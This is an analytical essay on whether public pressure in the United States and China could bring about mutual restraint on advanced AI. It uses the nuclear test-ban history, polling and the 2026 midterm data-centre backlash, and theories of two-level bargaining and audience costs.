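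The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following spring. Protests continued, and thousands of women marched in American cities in November 1961, but they did not stop the United States from resuming tests too. Like the officials in the North Korea scenario, Kennedy gave less weight to opponents of nuclear weapons once the other side had acted.

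After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both leaders had stronger reasons of their own to want an agreement. Kennedy also feared that more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. In June 1963 he gave a speech calling for peace with the Soviet Union, and the next month negotiators in Moscow agreed on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. A complete ban had failed largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

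Influence now ran mainly from the president to the public. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and early letters to Congress were heavily against it. He defended it on television and encouraged a citizens' committee, which included veterans of the earlier campaign, to advertise and recruit well-known supporters. In Louis Harris polls, unqualified approval rose from about half the public in July to about four in five in September. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

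Kennedy also had to bargain with insiders. The military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up a strong programme of underground tests, maintained its weapons laboratories and stayed ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. This fits Saunders's argument well, because the chiefs could have frightened senators and voters, and Kennedy won their support by making commitments that limited what the treaty achieved.

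In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf described three ways citizens' movements affected American arms-control policy. Activists can make politicians fear losing votes, strengthen members of Congress and other elites who share their goals, or supply ideas and information that officials use in arguments inside the government. The last two do not require most voters to care deeply, which helps explain how a movement could matter even after Stevenson's defeat.

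The movement kept fallout on the agenda for years and gave Kennedy allies when he needed them. It did not determine when he signed, and he might have sought some agreement without it after the danger of the Cuban missile crisis. Its influence is easiest to see in what the treaty covered. Governments stopped the tests that put strontium-90 in milk but continued testing underground, out of public view. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, and many people who had worried about fallout lost interest.

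An AI agreement could repeat this pattern. Leaders might ban a use of AI that frightens voters, such as machines that decide to launch an attack, while development continued inside data centres. Such a ban could be worth having, as the end of most atmospheric testing was, but it could also remove public pressure for further limits.

### When the public wants more weapons

Before he signed the test ban, Kennedy had helped persuade Americans that they were losing an arms race. As a senator, he warned of a "missile gap", saying that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles faster than the United States, when in fact the United States was ahead. According to Singer, both Eisenhower and Kennedy proposed larger defence budgets than the military required, largely because the public pressed them to close the supposed gap.

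Singer gives several cases in which public opinion affected policy on technologies that most people did not understand. The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 shocked Americans and pushed their government into a space race that it had tried to avoid. It also contributed to the creation of the advanced military research agency now called DARPA. In Britain in the mid-1930s, public worry about the cost discouraged the government from building up its defences against Germany.

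These examples count against the claim that public opinion is irrelevant, but they give little reason to expect voters to bring about restraint. In the two American cases, the public helped to speed up a race. In the British case, it held back one side while the other continued to arm. The missile gap is also weak evidence of independent public pressure, because politicians, including Kennedy, had encouraged the fear that presidents then responded to. Sputnik is better evidence, since anyone with a radio could learn that the Soviet satellite was overhead.

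Singer's own research examined how people in Britain, Taiwan and Israel react to newer technologies. He found that people prefer to buy technology from friendly countries, and become more willing to bear economic costs when an adversary competes with their country in technology. They also respond hawkishly to threats even when much better defences, such as Israel's Iron Dome system against rockets, protect them from physical harm. Safer AI or stronger cyber defences may therefore not calm the public, even if a leader promises they will. But Taiwan and Israel face enemies close to their borders, and Americans may react less strongly to a rival across an ocean.

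He also argues that newer technologies bring national security closer to ordinary people, who use some of these technologies every day. In March 2023 the head of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, asked its 150 million American users to tell their representatives what they loved about it. Congress still passed a law in April 2024 to force the app's sale or ban it. TikTok's users failed to prevent the law even though they had an obvious personal interest, a simple demand and an easy way to contact politicians. People who want a pact on advanced AI would be defending something much less familiar than a popular app.

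### Did Congress follow the public on AI?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tried to measure who influenced whom in the early American debate on AI. He collected about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag "#AI" and 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress. The messages date from 2017 to 2019, Trump's first three years in office and well before ChatGPT. He also used 5,773 New York Times articles to track media attention.

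Schiff used keywords to identify which messages discussed innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, then counted the messages in each week and tested whether one group wrote more when the other did. The table shows how much each group's output differed from its weekly average when the other group wrote one standard deviation more than usual (a measure of how much a figure normally varies).

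| Subject | Share of public AI messages | Share of Congress's AI messages | Congress, when the public was more active | Public, when Congress was more active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI overall | 100% | 100% | +22.4% | +2.4% |
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | +20.2% | +1.7% |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | +13.1% (could be chance) | +2.8% (could be chance) |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | +3.7% (could be chance) | +1.4% (could be chance) |

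Statistically, the link from the public's messages about AI to Congress's was almost as strong as the link in the other direction. The contrast between 22.4% and 2.4% is misleading because Congress posted so few messages. It posted fewer than seven about AI in an average week, so an increase of 22.4% meant one or two more. The public posted about 31,000, so an increase of 2.4% meant about 750 more. Both links could arise if the same news story prompted everyone to write in the same week.

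Schiff therefore tested whether the public's messages from the previous two weeks helped predict what Congress posted, after controlling for Congress's own earlier messages and the newspaper's coverage. They did, accounting for about 9% to 10% of the variation in congressional attention to AI. Congress's earlier messages did not predict the public's to a comparable degree. This is better evidence that public attention came first, although Schiff warns against treating it as proof of cause. Members of Congress might have been slower to react to the same events.

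The results also differed by subject. Congress seemed to respond when the public discussed AI's economic promise, but there was no clear effect when the public discussed its ethical risks. There was no sign that either side led the other on competition, even though the share of Congress's AI messages that mentioned it rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in three years. Schiff suggests that politicians may have been listening to military and foreign-policy experts. But Congress posted only 187 messages on competition in the whole period, so his test could easily have missed a modest public influence.

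If he is right, rivalry framing entered Congress from the source that Jacobs and Page would expect. Schiff also measured an unusual part of the public. People who put "#AI" in their messages probably included many who worked in technology or wanted to sell it, which may explain why they wrote about innovation almost four times as often as ethics. The counts measure attention rather than opinion, so a senator who posted more about AI after a week of heavy public posting about it might have been calling for limits or for a faster race.

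*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it.

| Officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The 25-point rise among Republicans shows how quickly politicians' views can change before their party has settled on a position. It doesn't show that they were responding to voters. Public concern about AI was rising over the same period, but officials could also try ChatGPT and read the news themselves. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether officials changed their minds more where residents had become more worried.

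Local officials cannot negotiate with China, but Hatz and colleagues point out that city policies can influence state law, as Seattle's did in Washington. In the two surveys combined, 52% of these officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how it would affect international conflict. Politicians with so little settled opinion are probably easier to influence, but lobbyists and party leaders can influence them as easily as voters can.

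## What did voters' concern about AI change in the United States by late 2026?

On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Donald Trump's tax and spending bill. Much of the AI industry had wanted the ban, but even Republican voters opposed it in the Common Sense Media poll. Events in the days before the vote suggest that public opinion influenced senators less than the result implies.

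The House had passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote it so that states regulating AI would lose access to some federal broadband money. State attorneys general and many Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions because she wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Child-safety groups rejected the compromise, and within about a day she abandoned it and moved to strike the whole provision. By then its supporters knew they had lost, and Cruz himself voted to remove it, so the 99-to-1 vote greatly overstates how many senators had opposed the ban all along.

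Few voters are likely to have followed one clause of an enormous bill. Most of the visible pressure came from state officials and organised groups, much as Knopf's account of arms control would suggest. Public opinion helped them, because senators risked nothing with voters by opposing the ban but could expect attack advertisements about children if they defended it. At most, opinion ruled out the ban, without forcing Congress to limit AI.

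Trump then pursued the same goal without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some leftover broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled. But as of the end of November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws.

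### Trump held his position while other Republicans moved

In September 2026, 23% of Americans thought Trump had handled AI well and 57% thought he had handled it poorly, according to The Daily Beast's account of a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll. The gap was 34 points overall and 61 points among independents. In March, the overall gap was about 25 points. If each poll questioned roughly 1,000 people, that change is a little larger than chance would usually produce.

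Some of this was probably dislike of Trump in general. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters in November, about six in ten disapproved of his presidency as a whole, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). But in the mid-September survey of likely voters, his AI policy was less popular than he was, even among Republicans, mainly because many of them had no view of it.

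Trump's unpopularity on AI did not visibly change his position before the election. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) reported in August that he was still defending data centres while politicians in both parties backed away from them. He said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a big one for the jobs and taxes. Later he called people who didn't want one in their community "stupid people". After the election he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails, but he threatened to penalise American companies that built data centres abroad.

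The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so voters could punish him only through other Republicans, some of whom did change course. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Texas shut down its automatic system after the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state still issuing some permits. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for a Texas Senate seat, also reversed his view.

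We would expect this contrast from the fourth condition for mutual restraint, since the politicians who moved were those facing election. Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called his pause one "in name only", and Paxton lost too. Voters may have doubted that the two men meant it, or they may have been voting against Republicans whatever the candidates said about data centres.

### What did 56% of voters say?

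Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3 and will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI.

That claim relies on NBC News' exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, which adds up to the widely repeated 56%. Accounts of the question differ. Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, while the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a question about "AI and data centers". Under either wording, the 56% could include voters who were angry about their electricity bills, and under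 the narrower one it would leave out voters who feared losing control of AI but had no objection to a local data centre. It therefore cannot show how many voters cared about advanced AI itself.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. American television networks have usually used the same exit poll, so this may be the same evidence reported twice.

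Other polls make the issue look far less important:

| What the poll asked | Poll | Result for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| How much the issue mattered to the respondent's vote for Congress | NBC News exit poll, November | 56% said it was crucial or a major factor |
| The most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October | 3% named AI data centres |
| The most important issue in deciding the vote for Congress | New York Times/Siena, October | Less than 1% named AI and data centres |
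| How voters ranked 11 issues | Gallup | 10th, ahead of climate change only |

The NBC October result comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and the last two come from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that is wary of AI regulation. The figures are compatible because voters can call many issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. A politician whose voters care somewhat about AI and a great deal about prices can usually disappoint them on AI without losing their votes.

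The Reason article, which argues that data centres did matter, replies that concern about them overlaps with concern about the cost of living. Voters' main worry about data centres is that they will raise electricity prices, and the cost of living was the most common top issue in the NBC October poll. A voter who blames a data centre for their power bill may well have named prices as their top issue. This is a good reason not to treat the 3% as a full measure of how much data centres mattered to voters. It also means that some of the anger would fade if electricity became cheaper.

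The state results suggest that heavy campaigning on AI added little to voters' concern. In Ohio, where data centres dominated much of the Senate race, 55% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The share was 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi, according to the Cato Institute. If advertisements had created the concern, the gap between Ohio and Mississippi would probably have been wider, though national news reached voters in both states.

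### How much of the result was about AI?

A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Trump was unpopular. CBS News (2026) described the vote as "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Most voters thought that his tariffs had hurt the economy, that his immigration enforcement had gone too far and that military action against Iran had been the wrong decision. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters said they had voted for Congress partly to express opposition to him.

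Voters who cared about AI and data centres favoured Democrats. But Knox (2026) reports in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* that, in the NBC exit poll, Democrats had the edge on every issue except immigration, so voters who cared about almost any other issue would have leaned the same way.

The best attempt to separate AI's effect on voting from other influences is an August survey of 1,000 American adults. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that 65% opposed a data centre in their community, as did 52% of Republicans. Of all the opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link between opposing data centres and voting Democratic remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics.

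Turning against Trump could still have led voters to oppose data centres, rather than the reverse. A Republican who turned against him over tariffs might plan to vote for a Democrat and also sour on the data centres he kept praising. A stronger test would compare how the vote had changed since 2024 in places with a proposed data centre and in similar places without one.

Candidates who campaigned on data centres had mixed results. Sherrod Brown, who won the Ohio Senate race, ran advertisements calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that a leaked memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee called the issue "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Nationally, however, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason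 magazine suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. Candidates in the hardest races may also have been more willing to try a new issue. Either way, the advertising data give little support to the idea that the issue won the election.

### The money avoided the subject

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which had significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South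 Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

Their largest fight was in June, in the Democratic primary for a New York City seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Bores came second despite about $15 million in support from Public First. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Leading the Future could still claim to have beaten a prominent advocate of regulation, and Bores's defeat may frighten other legislators.

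In the general election, the industry network did badly where it took risks. It spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom the industry network or Public First backed in the closest races also lost, but the national swing was so large that many of them would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements.

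The networks' caution may be more informative than their results. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, noted that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. A group that wants light regulation would have little reason to hide it if it thought voters agreed. Leading the Future's silence therefore suggests that it expected the argument to lose votes. Zaller thought studies of speeches would miss this kind of influence by public opinion. But Public First also avoided the subject, so its strategists apparently doubted that AI safety would win many votes.

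Some candidates campaigned openly on advanced AI and won. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and said before the election that AI was the most important issue. He tied AI to jobs and affordability, so even his victory does not show how many people would vote for a ban on its own.

### From data centres to frontier AI

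Voters expressed their views most directly in local ballot measures. They approved 40 of 41 measures to restrict data centres, in 13 states, by Truthout's count (Reason counts two defeats). In Alhambra, California, 82% voted for a ban. The results are lopsided partly because campaigners put such measures on the ballot where they expect to win. Of the measures that passed, 21 were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute. The measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, but they have legal force, unlike poll responses, and they added to more than 500 existing local bans and moratoriums.

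These votes give only a weak mandate for limits on frontier AI, the most advanced models, because most opponents of data centres want something else. The researchers writing in The Conversation asked opponents to explain why, in their own words, they objected. The first two columns below show the findings, and the other two are a rough judgement of what might satisfy each group.

| Reason people gave | Share of respondents | What might satisfy them | Would it limit frontier AI? |
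|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% | Limits on water use and pollution, or a different site | Only by raising costs |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% | A different site | No |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% | Testing and binding rules for AI models | Possibly |
| Higher utility bills | 10% | Making companies pay for the power they use | Only by raising costs |

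Congress could address most of these complaints without restricting AI models. If a company trained the same system in another county with cleaner power, people living near the original site would get what they voted for.

If enough places refused data centres, American companies might end up with less computing power than they had planned. That would slow them down, but it would restrain only the United States, because local votes against data centres give China no reason to hold back. Companies could also build in other countries. The Cato Institute mentions a $15 billion expansion of Google's data centres in Malaysia as a possible sign of this.

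An agreement with China would also divide the coalition. Democrats and Republicans both oppose nearby data centres, but they disagree about working with other countries and about whether America must lead in AI. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A Republican farmer could oppose a data centre because he worries about his well and still want the United States to beat China.

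Supporters of restraint can reasonably reply that political coalitions seldom agree on everything and that the same people could support both causes. According to CBS News, voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose data centres in their community, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear "about being replaced by AI". Data centres are also among the few parts of the AI industry that people can see, which may help them grasp AI's dangers, much as strontium-90 in milk helped parents grasp the danger of nuclear tests.

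Politicians can use such a link. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres but also called for a pause in AI development. A representative like him doesn't need a separate mandate for each position, as long as the voters who elected him over data centres don't object to the others.

The coalition could probably support domestic rules such as safety testing, which both parties' voters already favour. Its support for a pact with China is much less certain. The coalition could also shrink quickly if politicians dealt with the visible harms first, as opposition to nuclear testing did when the tests moved underground.

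### What happened between the election and early December

The Senate's first move after the election dealt with those visible harms. On November 9 it voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change federal permitting and direct regulators to protect electricity customers from costs related to data centres. The vote was procedural, and Republican senators had helped introduce the bill in September, before the election. But the 73 votes had to include some Republicans, because Democrats and their allies hold fewer seats than that in both the old Senate and the new one.

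Legislation on frontier AI moved more slowly. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". In June, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the original proposal would have overridden some state AI laws for three years.

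After the election, Trahan began rewriting the draft bill. Her version, released on November 19, would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The rewrite is the clearest sign that the election result shifted a policy on frontier AI, because the coming Democratic majority gave Trahan less need for a Republican partner, but so far only the draft has changed.

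More than two dozen House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Yet some incoming Democratic committee leaders reportedly lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. On December 1, Democratic senators re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI, while Schumer had not said whether he supported one.

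The strongest bipartisan push was to restrict China's access to advanced chips. In late October, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned but got his job back 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the company's board. Leaders of both parties in the House then supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The scandal seems to have created this momentum more than the election did. The restrictions would also be a form of rivalry, not mutual restraint, because the United States would accept no limit on its own AI in return.

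The White House changed little in response to the vote. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, but this again concerned the rivalry with China. Trump's orders on AI remained in force, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out. The voluntary White House accord and the dialogue with China both predated the election, so its result cannot explain them.

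Early December is too soon to judge what the election will change, because the new Congress does not meet until January. With 56 senators, Democrats will still need four Republicans to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that can block most bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat votes in favour, they will need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican House members. A treaty with China would also need 11 Republican senators, and only the president could negotiate it. Congress can hold hearings, demand documents and withhold money, which could make racing more awkward for Trump, but it cannot make him seek an agreement.

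States may regulate AI well before Congress does. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships. Some Republicans want stronger rules as well. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He opposes the three-year override of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Laws like his could bind American developers, but the Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so states could not require anything of China in return.

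## Could public pressure also work in China?

Mutual restraint on AI also requires a Chinese government that wants limits, or at least expects to suffer for refusing them. Even if American voters got everything they wanted on AI by the end of 2027, including a federal limit on how powerful a model any company could train and a president too afraid to repeal it, China could still train larger models. The United States would be holding back alone, and perhaps not for long, since Americans' support for limits drops when they are told that China is getting ahead.

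### What each side could accept

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) compared international negotiation to a game that each leader plays at two tables, one with the foreign government and the other with the legislators, officials and interest groups at home whose support the leader needs. A country's "win-set" is his term for all the deals that its own side would accept. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

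In an invented example, the United States and China have agreed in principle to cap the size of AI training runs but must still settle how many times a year foreign inspectors may visit each country's data centres. The Americans want many visits and the Chinese want few. The Senate would approve a pact with 20 visits or more, China's leaders would accept up to 40, and the negotiators always split the difference.

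| Pressure from American voters | Fewest visits the US would accept | Most visits China would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 | A pact with 30 visits |
| They distrust China and want stricter checks | 30 | 40 | A pact with 35 visits |
| They want much stricter checks | 50 | 40 | No pact |
| They insist on an American cap whatever China does | Does not matter | None | The US caps its own companies and China does not |

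Moderate distrust helps the president, who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject any pact with fewer than 30 inspection visits. American negotiators used this argument in the 1970s, when the Secretary of State repeatedly warned Panama that a canal treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But too much distrust leaves no deal that both sides would accept. And if voters force an American cap regardless of what China does, the president can no longer offer one in exchange for inspections, so China's leaders lose their reason to admit inspectors.

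The failed pact could still succeed if China's leaders changed their minds. If an accident frightened them into accepting up to 60 visits, the two sides could settle on 55. Fear would matter because, as Putnam explains, people compare a deal with having no deal, so those who would lose little without one accept fewer deals.

A government can also break its word without intending to. Putnam called it involuntary defection when a leader signs a deal in good faith and his own side then rejects it. Chinese negotiators have to consider this risk with any American president who needs the Senate's approval.

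The approval a leader needs at home doesn't have to be democratic. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty, which limited warships. China's legislature would not defy President Xi Jinping, but the country's generals, officials and companies would have to carry out an AI pact, and they could resist or delay. But some might welcome it. Putnam noted that groups in one country sometimes want what a foreign government is demanding. A Chinese official who has argued for stricter safety tests could tell colleagues that a pact with Washington now depended on those tests.

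### Who could punish a Chinese leader?

Audience costs may seem to affect only leaders who face elections. In 2008 Jessica Weeks, who later worked on the experiments about hawks and doves, argued that many autocrats face them too. Their audience is the small group of party bosses, generals and security chiefs who could remove them. She identified three conditions for such a group to make a leader's threats believable:

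- Its members can act together against the leader, and would gain by doing so.
- They think it worse to back down from a threat than never to have made one.
- Foreign governments can see that the leader is at risk.

The hardest part of removing a leader is often getting officials to act together. An official who moves against the leader alone may go to prison, so each will join a plot only if confident that the others will. A leader who controls the secret police and senior appointments can destroy that confidence. Nikita Khrushchev did not personally control the secret police, and in 1964 his colleagues removed him as Soviet leader after securing the KGB's support. Nearly all of them kept their posts, whereas plotters under Joseph Stalin could have expected to be shot.

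Weeks tested the argument on armed disputes between 1946 and 1999. She reasoned that a country that believes a threat should be less likely to respond with military action. After accounting for factors such as military power, alliances and distance, she estimated that countries responded militarily about 27% of the time when the challenger was a democracy or a single-party state. The figure was about 37% for military regimes and 48% for "personalist" regimes, in which one person controls security and appointments. Only the personalist figure differed clearly from the figure for democracies.

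These results undermine the idea that only democracies can make believable threats. They are weaker evidence about promises of restraint. A Politburo might punish a leader for humiliating the country with an empty threat, but be pleased to learn that he had secretly broken an AI pact. Its members would probably hear of the breach even without a free press, but they would have little reason to punish him if they approved of it.

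China has also changed since 1999. It removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi has dismissed many senior officers. By Weeks's criteria, both steps make the regime more personalist. If Xi's colleagues are less able to punish him, they are also less able to hold him to an AI pact or push him towards one. Whether China agrees to limits would then depend heavily on what Xi fears.

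### Protest as a message to foreigners

Ordinary Chinese people cannot vote Xi out, but the government sometimes lets them protest. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, Weiss (2013) explained how this can affect diplomacy. A crowd that gathers to denounce a foreign country may turn on its own government, and dispersing it risks a backlash. Allowing a protest therefore shows foreign governments that Beijing would find concessions difficult, while stopping one shows that Beijing will risk anger at home to keep diplomacy going.

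Weiss compared two crises between China and the United States. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the Chinese government permitted large protests. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, and the government kept protesters off the streets. She found that the government's handling of protest affected how resolved American officials thought China was.

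The Diplomat's *Jessica Chen Weiss* (2014), an interview about her book on Chinese nationalist protests, calls it an oversimplification to believe that the Communist Party switches nationalism on and off. But Beijing has good reason to exaggerate the pressure it is under. According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, it has extensive means of controlling opinion, yet often tells other governments that popular nationalism limits its room to compromise. In Putnam's terms, it is claiming a small win-set. Foreign governments cannot easily check this claim because the Chinese state controls how much of the public's anger they can see.

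Online anger can serve the same purpose. In *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, Chubb (2026) reconstructed the 2012 crisis over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea that both China and the Philippines claim. A wave of online nationalism drew attention to China's threats and helped deter the Philippines from resisting when China seized the shoal. The state also visibly managed the anger, which gave some assurance that China would not carry out its threats if the Philippines held back.

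In all these cases, the public was angry with foreigners. No crowd demanded that China limit its own power, so the cases give little reason to expect popular pressure for restraint on AI. But Weiss's argument suggests one way Beijing could show it was serious about a pact. If Chinese nationalists attacked the pact as a surrender and the government silenced them, American officials could take this as a sign that Xi meant to keep it. The sign would be weaker than in 2001 if the attacks were only online, because deleting posts is much less risky than confronting a crowd.

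### Can the government make restraint popular?

A Chinese leader who wanted a pact would have to explain it to people who have heard for years about rivalry with the United States. Two sets of experiments suggest that a leader could do this.

In 2015, Quek and Johnston surveyed Chinese respondents about an imaginary conflict with Japan to test ways for leaders to reduce public pressure to fight (*Can China Back Down?*, 2017). The left-hand column below lists four approaches that seemed to help, and the right-hand column gives a rough judgement of how each might apply to AI.

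| What leaders could do in the conflict with Japan | How it might apply to an AI pact |
|---|---|
| Threaten economic sanctions instead of force | Keep competing commercially while limiting the most dangerous systems |
| Appeal to China's identity as a peaceful country | Present limits as what a peaceful power would choose |
| Point to the cost of war for China's development | Hard to use, because limits on AI could themselves slow development |
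| Accept mediation by the United Nations | Let a UN body propose the limits, so that they do not look like an American demand |

The argument about development might be the biggest obstacle to a pact. Chinese leaders regard AI as central to the country's economic future, so they would need to persuade people that an accident or a war would do more harm than going slower. American military threats also tended to make respondents in the experiment more hostile. A president who boasted of forcing China into a pact could make it harder for Xi to sign.

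In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) used two experiments to test how Chinese citizens react to their government's statements during territorial disputes. One experiment used an imaginary crisis, and the other selectively reminded people of recent events. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, much as Americans do. But they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. Approval also rose when the government said that restraint now would bring success later.

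A Chinese leader might therefore limit AI while still talking about overtaking the United States. Such talk could make a pact easier to accept in China but harder to accept in America, where most voters already doubt that the Communist Party would keep an AI agreement. Tønnesson (2023), in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, found that over three decades China tended to back down when it risked a major war, while still using heavy rhetoric. American officials who judged China's intentions from its speeches alone could miss a willingness to stop.

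Official messages can also have more than one audience. *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs* lists several reasons a state might publicise a dispute, such as mobilising its citizens, threatening foreigners, diverting attention or pacifying people, and argues against treating them as rival explanations. A burst of hostile coverage of American AI could be a bargaining tactic and still make Chinese readers more suspicious of a pact.

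The Chinese state also cannot make people believe whatever it likes. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese opinion and international conflict, concludes that citizens judge conflicts for themselves and that their support for hawkish policies can fade. It also finds that popular nationalism reduced imports and investment from Japan during the 2012 dispute over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan calls the Senkakus. Leaders who stir up nationalist anger may therefore harm their own economy.

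Beijing could probably win public acceptance for limits on AI, but rivalry looks easier to promote. Weiss and Dafoe found that reminders of past injustice by foreign powers also raised approval of the government, but a leader who used such reminders to defend a pact would strengthen the distrust that threatens it. The experiments also measured reactions to a few messages about avoiding a fight, which is different from giving up progress in a technology for years. If the government persuaded people to support restraint, it could later persuade many of them to drop it, so their support would do little to reassure Washington.

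### What Chinese people say about AI

In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities, for their views on AI. Many graduates of these universities go on to influential jobs. The results are now dated because AI systems have become far more capable since then.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
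| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the US | 26% | 61% |
| AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race | 17% | 64% |

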